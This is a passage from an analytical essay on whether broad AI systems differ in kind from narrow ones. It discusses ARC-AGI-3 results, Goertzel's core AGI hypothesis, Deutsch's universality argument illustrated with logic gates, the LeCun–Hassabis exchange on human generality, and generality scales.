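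The best evidence that Astra learns efficiently is how few actions it takes. ARC Prize reports that on 96 percent of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It also found that Astra described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them, which looks more like working out a game than recalling one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who sees "a meaningful step change" in solving new environments and in how efficiently the model learns them. OpenAI chose the quotation for a product launch, but the foundation's own action counts support it.

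In Chollet's terms, however, the number of actions measures only experience during the test. His formula also counts what the system had before it started, and no score on ARC-AGI-3 does. Astra may have learned each game quickly because it is good at learning, or because its training included a vast number of similar games. Keeping the test games private prevents a developer from storing their solutions, but once the format is public, a company can still generate thousands of imitations with hidden rules and train a model on them. Chollet wanted a test nobody could practise for, and a series with a known format can't fully meet that requirement.

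Even the high score with reasoning effort set to "none" has two possible explanations. The model may grasp new rules so easily that it needs little deliberation, or training may have made this kind of exploration routine. A test that kept the same demands but changed the format could help separate these explanations, for instance by hiding rules in a series of letters or a simulated negotiation. Heavy preparation for grid games would be a poor explanation if Astra again needed fewer steps than most people, but a good one if its performance dropped sharply, as Opus 5's did.

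So the September results are strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of unfamiliar small games from little play. They are weaker evidence that it would learn to fold laundry or run a new office procedure as quickly, and they don't show how much training Astra needed to gain this ability.

### The case for measuring breadth instead

Dhar and colleagues doubt that tests of intelligence are worth optimizing for. They compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with results from LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Models that scored higher on ARC were not necessarily the ones people preferred, and the ranking did not reliably hold on practical tests such as answering questions or extracting names from text. They conclude that evaluators should measure performance across a wide and representative range of tasks, and update the sample as people's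 needs change.

A low correlation with LMArena doesn't show that ARC fails to measure learning. People may prefer an answer because it is clear, friendly or well informed, and a chatbot can give such answers without being quick to learn a new game. But the criticism does count against Chollet, because he says a good benchmark should establish how well success on it predicts success at real tasks. Someone who uses an ARC score to choose an office assistant needs to know how well the score predicts office work.

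The alternative also has a problem, because Dhar and colleagues define generality in two incompatible ways. They first define it as average performance across tasks. Later, because an average hides which items a model fails, they measure how widely its successes spread over levels of difficulty. They credit this second measure to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but their formula differs from the original. Under their formula, a system would become less "general" as it learned to do more. It would score 3.5 if it did everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, 0.31 if it did everything up to 5, and 0.11 if it did everything up to 10. The first definition suits their purposes better, ideally alongside results at each level of difficulty.

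Measured that way, breadth can include learning, depending on when the evaluator draws the tasks. If all the tasks come from the old list of 1,000, the bundle and the learner both score 50 percent. If half are new and the evaluator draws them after both systems are final, the bundle's expected score is 25 percent and the learner's is 45. An employer whose work rarely changes can reasonably use the old list, but one whose staff face unfamiliar problems every week should include many new tasks.

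## Whether a broad system differs in kind from a narrow one

A bundle of 500 programs and a learner that has picked up 500 tasks can have the same coverage, but most people would probably call them different kinds of machine. Someone who says that a broad system differs in kind from a narrow one could mean any of three things:

- A jump in a measured curve: a small increase in something, such as the size of a model, produces a large increase in a score.
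- A different inner process: the broad system arrives at its answers in a way that the narrow one doesn't.
- A reach with no fixed limit: some tasks stay beyond the narrow system however much time, memory and practice it gets, while nothing in some stated area stays beyond the broad one.

Suppose two children take a reading test of 500 common words. One recognizes each word by its shape, while the other knows which sounds the letters stand for. Both get full marks, so there is no jump between their scores even though they read by different processes. Only the second child can read "blunk", or any other regularly spelled word that nobody has shown her. A third child also knows the letter sounds but is short-sighted. A pair of glasses raises his score from 5 to 95 percent overnight, although he reads by the same process as before.

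Some claims about AI require a jump in capability but not a different process. *Sudden emergence*, on Issa Rice's wiki, describes the hypothesis that developers will produce mostly inconsequential systems and then, abruptly, extremely capable ones. That could happen even if the last system worked just like its predecessors. Descartes's claim does require a different process, because he contrasted reason with a collection of special-purpose parts. Thorndike's quantity hypothesis rules out a new process but allows a jump if a few more connections bring many more tasks within reach.

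### Goertzel's core AGI hypothesis

Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, restates what he called the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. Under this hypothesis, creating and studying artificial intelligences with broad scope (human level or greater, for example) and strong generalization "is at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying ones with much narrower scope and weaker generalization. He reports that most researchers around the AGI conferences have worked on some version of this hypothesis since 2006, but that the wider field is far from agreement.

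Goertzel's hypothesis compares two kinds of research, and only indirectly two kinds of machine. A skyscraper and a garden shed obey the same physics, but nobody can build a skyscraper by scaling up the plans for a shed. The hypothesis similarly requires a broad system to have a different design from a narrow one, and so presumably a different inner process. It doesn't require a sudden jump in scores. It also doesn't require unlimited reach, since Goertzel accepts that every real system will learn some things unacceptably slowly.

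The hypothesis also combines broad scope with strong generalization, so it doesn't cover a system that has only broad scope. Goertzel thought the language models of 2023 were such systems. He called them "closed-scope" because, in his view, they could do only the kinds of task that people had already illustrated on the internet. That scope is wider than any one person's, which makes the models look general, but he still considered them narrow AI. On his view, then, a system could do a very large share of human tasks without differing in kind from a narrow one.

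One of Goertzel's reasons is that a narrow system usually needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it when its task changes a little, whereas people adapt by themselves. This separates a person from a chess program, but it is less convincing for language models, which can switch from a business letter to a sonnet without reprogramming. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that the scope of newer models is less closed than he thought, though training on similar games could explain the results.

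His other reason is that people keep inventing new tasks, while a closed-scope system depends on what people could do when its makers collected the training data. The internet shows people doing many things that nobody knew how to do a century ago, and in 50 years it will presumably show many more. But this argument compares one model at one moment with all of humanity over a century. Few individuals invent even one new kind of task, and those who do build on other people's work. It would be fairer to compare one model to one person, or a community of people to a large community of models that can build on one another's results.

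If the hypothesis is right, a machine that does half the tasks on a list may be nowhere near halfway to general intelligence. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, concluded that testing for human-level AGI may be fairly straightforward, for instance by having a robot graduate from school, but that measures of partial progress are more controversial and problematic. We would expect this if broad systems need a different design, but also if researchers simply disagreed about task lists and weights, so it is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

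The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't refute him. Goertzel compares the missing definition of AGI to biologists' missing definition of life, which doesn't stop them from studying viruses. His analogy can be extended to differences in kind, since a dog and a stone differ in kind even though viruses are hard to classify.

### How one addition can make a system universal

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that the range of things some systems can do grows for a while and then jumps from limited to universal. A system is universal in some area if it can do everything in that area. In computing, a universal system is one that can emulate any other system, according to Wolfram Science.

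Logic circuits show how one addition can produce such a leap. Two inputs, A and B, that are each yes or no can combine in four ways. A function answers yes or no for each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. An AND gate answers yes when both inputs are yes, and an OR gate answers yes when at least one is. However many of these gates you connect, you can build only four of the 16 functions: A, B, A AND B, and A OR B.

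Changing an input of an AND or OR gate from no to yes can never change its output from yes to no, and the same is true of any circuit built only from these gates. But for the function "exactly one of A and B", if A is yes and B changes from no to yes, the answer has to change from yes to no, so no number of AND and OR gates can compute it.

A NOT gate, which turns yes into no and no into yes, solves the problem:

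exactly one of A and B = (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

With AND, OR and NOT, you can build every function. For each combination of inputs that should give a yes, you write an expression that is true only for that combination, such as "A AND NOT B". Then you join these expressions with OR. If no combination should give a yes, you use "A AND NOT A". This method works for any number of inputs.

The leap depends on which part you add. The table shows how many functions you can build by adding different parts to AND and OR:

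| Addition to AND and OR | Functions of two inputs (out of 16) | Functions of four inputs (out of 65,536) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 166 |
| A gate for "at least two of these three" | 4 | 166 |
| A fixed "yes" and a fixed "no" | 6 | 168 |
| A gate for "exactly one of these two" | 8 | 32,768 |
| NOT | 16 | 65,536 |

A kit of AND and OR gates can build about 0.25 percent of the four-input functions. Adding a gate for "at least two of these three" doesn't change that, because AND and OR can already build it. Adding NOT raises coverage to 100 percent. Adding a gate for "exactly one" instead raises it to 50 percent, because the kit can then build every function that outputs no when all the inputs are no. Adding a fixed "yes" as well completes the kit, because "exactly one of A and yes" is the same as NOT A. So a repertoire can become universal in one large step or in two.

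### Whether minds are like the gates

Deutsch thinks human minds made such a leap. Fourmilab's review of his book describes a "phase transition to universality of the human mind" and calls people "universal explainers". On this view, people could come to understand any explanation.

Deutsch also believes that people think by a different process from other animals. In an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, he takes Richard Byrne's research on gorillas to show that apes learn useful behaviours from each other without understanding their purpose. He rejects the charge that anyone who sees a qualitative difference here must believe in a supernatural soul. The example of logic gates supports him on that point, since a NOT gate is an ordinary physical device.

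According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Deutsch argued in a talk that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The gates illustrate this, since someone could keep enlarging the kit with gates for "at least two of these three" without getting any closer to having NOT. The analogy doesn't show that today's AI lacks a comparable part.

For logic gates, we can list all 16 functions of two inputs and prove that AND and OR can't produce them all, but that adding NOT is enough. We have no list of every possible explanation, so we can't check whether people can understand all of them. If there were a kind of explanation that human minds couldn't form, we might never notice. Universality is also relative to an area. Decimal numerals can represent every whole number, but they can't represent the square root of 2 in full. A mind might likewise be universal for one kind of problem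 and limited for another.

Even an office computer from 1990 is computationally universal, given enough memory and time, so computational universality can't settle whether a broad system differs in kind from a narrow one. Deutsch therefore needs a universality of explanation, which is much harder to define.

Limits on time and memory weaken the analogy further. Consider a circuit with 20 inputs and at most 10,000 gates, each an AND, OR or NOT. The inputs can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible functions. Each gate has one of three types and takes its inputs from at most 10,020 places, which gives at most

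3 × 10,020² ≈ 301 million

choices per gate, or about 2 to the power of 28.2. With 10,000 gates, there are fewer than 2 to the power of 282,000 circuits. The kit can therefore build less than one in 2 to the power of 766,000 of the functions, although it is universal when the number of gates is unlimited.

Under this limit, the kits with and without NOT both cover almost none of the equally weighted list. But only the kit with NOT can compute the function "exactly one of A and B", which takes four gates. A leap in reach can therefore matter a great deal for tasks with short solutions while barely changing the share of all possible tasks that a real system can do.

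### Whether people are general

If people aren't general intelligences themselves, it is odd to say that a machine becomes a different kind of thing by matching their breadth. Stuart Armstrong made this case in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), calling humans "very far from being general intelligences". He argued that people would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computing machine picked at random would do.

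A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict such machines. That is a good reply, because a problem that every possible system fails can't show that people are narrower than another system. Armstrong answered that measures of intelligence not based on humans rank people fairly low. But those rankings depend heavily on how each measure weights problems, as Leike and Hutter showed for universal intelligence.

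The commenter also pointed out that people have specialized in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never had time to produce a specialized mind. If general ability is so weak, this success needs explaining. Armstrong suggested that a minimum of understanding and planning accomplishes a lot, especially when each generation builds on the last. Human abilities could still have limits on this account, but Armstrong was conceding that a modest amount of general ability can have very large effects.

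Armstrong also gave a toy model in which specialists beat generalists. Each system has a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose that these systems take equal effort to build:

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist has more power even though multiplying the scores penalizes weaknesses. Combining it with a spatial specialist might not help, because the two could interfere with each other, giving scores of 21, 21 and 5 and a power of 2,205. The result depends on how much effort each score is assumed to take. If the same effort produced a score of 20 in all three, the generalist's power would be 8,000. The model shows that breadth might take too much effort to be worth building, which is a separate question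 from whether it would make a system different in kind.

Another commenter suggested a position between Deutsch's and Armstrong's. The closest thing people have to general intelligence might be an ability to acquire skills by building a specialized module for each new field. This process would make people different from a system with a fixed collection of skills, but they might still be unable to learn fields that don't fit any way of thinking they are born with.

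### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues reject two common reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can already do a wide range of tasks. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialize in any task they choose. They reply that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, and that people can't match animals that navigate by echolocation. They think both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then uses humans as the example of it.

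The chess example depends on what counts as passing. Carlsen fails if he has to play better than the best machine, but he passes by almost any other standard. The example shows that human abilities have limits, but not that chess lies outside the range of things people can learn.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disputed LeCun's claim that people aren't general, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues report the reply as saying that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. Hassabis and Musk argue that brains are general in the way a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, is general, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, so they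 can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

Both claims could be true, because Hassabis is describing what people could do with unlimited resources, while LeCun and his co-authors are describing what people can do with the resources they have. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions before each move. A person following the program with pencil and paper, at one minute per position, would have to work day and night for nearly two years to make one move. The person could in principle play as well as the program, but would run out of time in any game with a clock.

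Each argument has a weakness. "Enough time, memory, and data" is a very generous condition, since with enough of all three, a table of stored answers could also master any task with a limited number of possible inputs. To distinguish a brain from such a table, Hassabis needs to address how much data it takes to learn. The tiny sliver is a share of all possible functions, and nearly all of those have no pattern to learn. Every system fails at them, so failing is not a sign of specialization.

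The two sides are also using the word "general" differently. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, lists four readings of the word:

- The system can solve all problems, which no AGI researcher has proposed as a goal.
- It can solve all the problems that people can.
- It can solve all computable problems.
- It can try to solve any problem that it can represent.

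Hassabis's defence of the brain comes closest to the third reading, with learning added. Most definitions of AGI that set a share of human tasks fit the second. The fourth does not imply that the system will succeed. Wang also quotes his 2007 statement with Goertzel that an AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". This claim is about what a machine could learn to do, so the share of tasks it can do now neither proves nor refutes it.

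Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for the field, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and to do useful things that people can't. They would judge systems partly by how quickly they learn new tasks. This criterion is close to the strong generalization in Goertzel's hypothesis. The two sides agree that adapting matters more than the number of tasks a system already does, but they disagree about whether to call the result general.

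### Levels of breadth instead of two classes

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees, and they replace the division between narrow and general with five levels above zero:

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 Single speciality | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
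| G.2 Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks in several domains that call for different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | Tasks in most domains of human thinking | none given |
| G.5 Fully general | All human cognitive tasks | none given |

The levels are meant for regulators. A scale is more useful for them than two classes because a specialized system can cause serious problems in its own field, but a system that works in many fields can also spread risks from one to another. Level G.3, however, is so wide that it includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a computer.

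A difference in kind can occur somewhere along a scale with levels. Temperature is a matter of degree, but ice at −1 °C has a different structure from water at 1 °C. The levels don't measure whether such a break occurs, since from G.2 upwards they depend on which tasks a system can do. A large enough bundle of narrow systems could therefore reach G.5 without being able to learn anything.

Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, treats intelligence as adaptability, which is a matter of degree. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more. Suppose two people can both mend tables perfectly after watching the same three demonstrations. Bennett argues that the faster learner, all else being equal, will also be able to mend something the other can't, such as a chair. On this view, better learning gradually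 widens the range of tasks a system can complete, and an AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

This ordering can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one. Adding a fixed "yes" and "no" to a kit of AND and OR gates lets it compute two more four-input functions. Adding NOT instead lets it compute 65,370 more, and the kit can then compute every logical function, with any number of inputs. Bennett's rule correctly ranks both new kits above the original, but it ranks them there whether the gain is two functions or 65,370.

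### What each side predicts

A steady rise in coverage doesn't rule out a different process. A child who learns words by shape and a child who sounds out letters might both improve by ten words a week on the same test. High coverage doesn't prove a different process either, because a bundle can have it too. To decide between the two sides, researchers would have to look for things that one side expects and the other doesn't:

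| Claim | Expected if there is a difference in kind | Expected if there is only a difference of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in a curve | The jump remains with partial credit and many models of similar size | The jump becomes a steep but smooth rise |
| Different process | Many unrelated new tasks depend on a part that narrow systems lack | Broad systems have more of the same parts |
| Closed scope | Success drops sharply outside the familiar range | Success falls steadily as tasks become less familiar |
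| Unlimited reach | More time, memory and instruction eventually remove every failure | Some failures remain however much help the system gets |

To test whether a broad system uses a different process from a narrow one, researchers could disable parts of it and check how well it still learns several kinds of new tasks. If it could no longer learn any of them but could still do familiar tasks, that would suggest a shared ability to learn, which a bundle of narrow systems doesn't have. If disabling each part affected only one kind of new task, that would suggest separate abilities.

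Training a model only on text from before some date, say 1900, would test Goertzel's claim about closed scope. If he is right, the model should do well on problems that people of the time could solve but make almost no progress on those that needed new methods, even with plenty of time and the chance to run experiments. If breadth is only a matter of degree, the model should solve some of the easier problems that needed new methods and fewer of the harder ones. The test would need a human comparison group, since most educated adults in 1900 would not have discovered relativity. Keeping later knowledge out of the training text and the instructions would also be hard.

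Unlimited reach is the hardest claim to test. Any test has a limited number of tasks, and a large enough bundle of narrow systems could pass them all, so success can never prove that a system has no limit. Failure is also inconclusive, because the system might have succeeded with more practice. A short proof can settle the question for logic gates because we know how each part works, but researchers don't yet understand brains or large language models that well.
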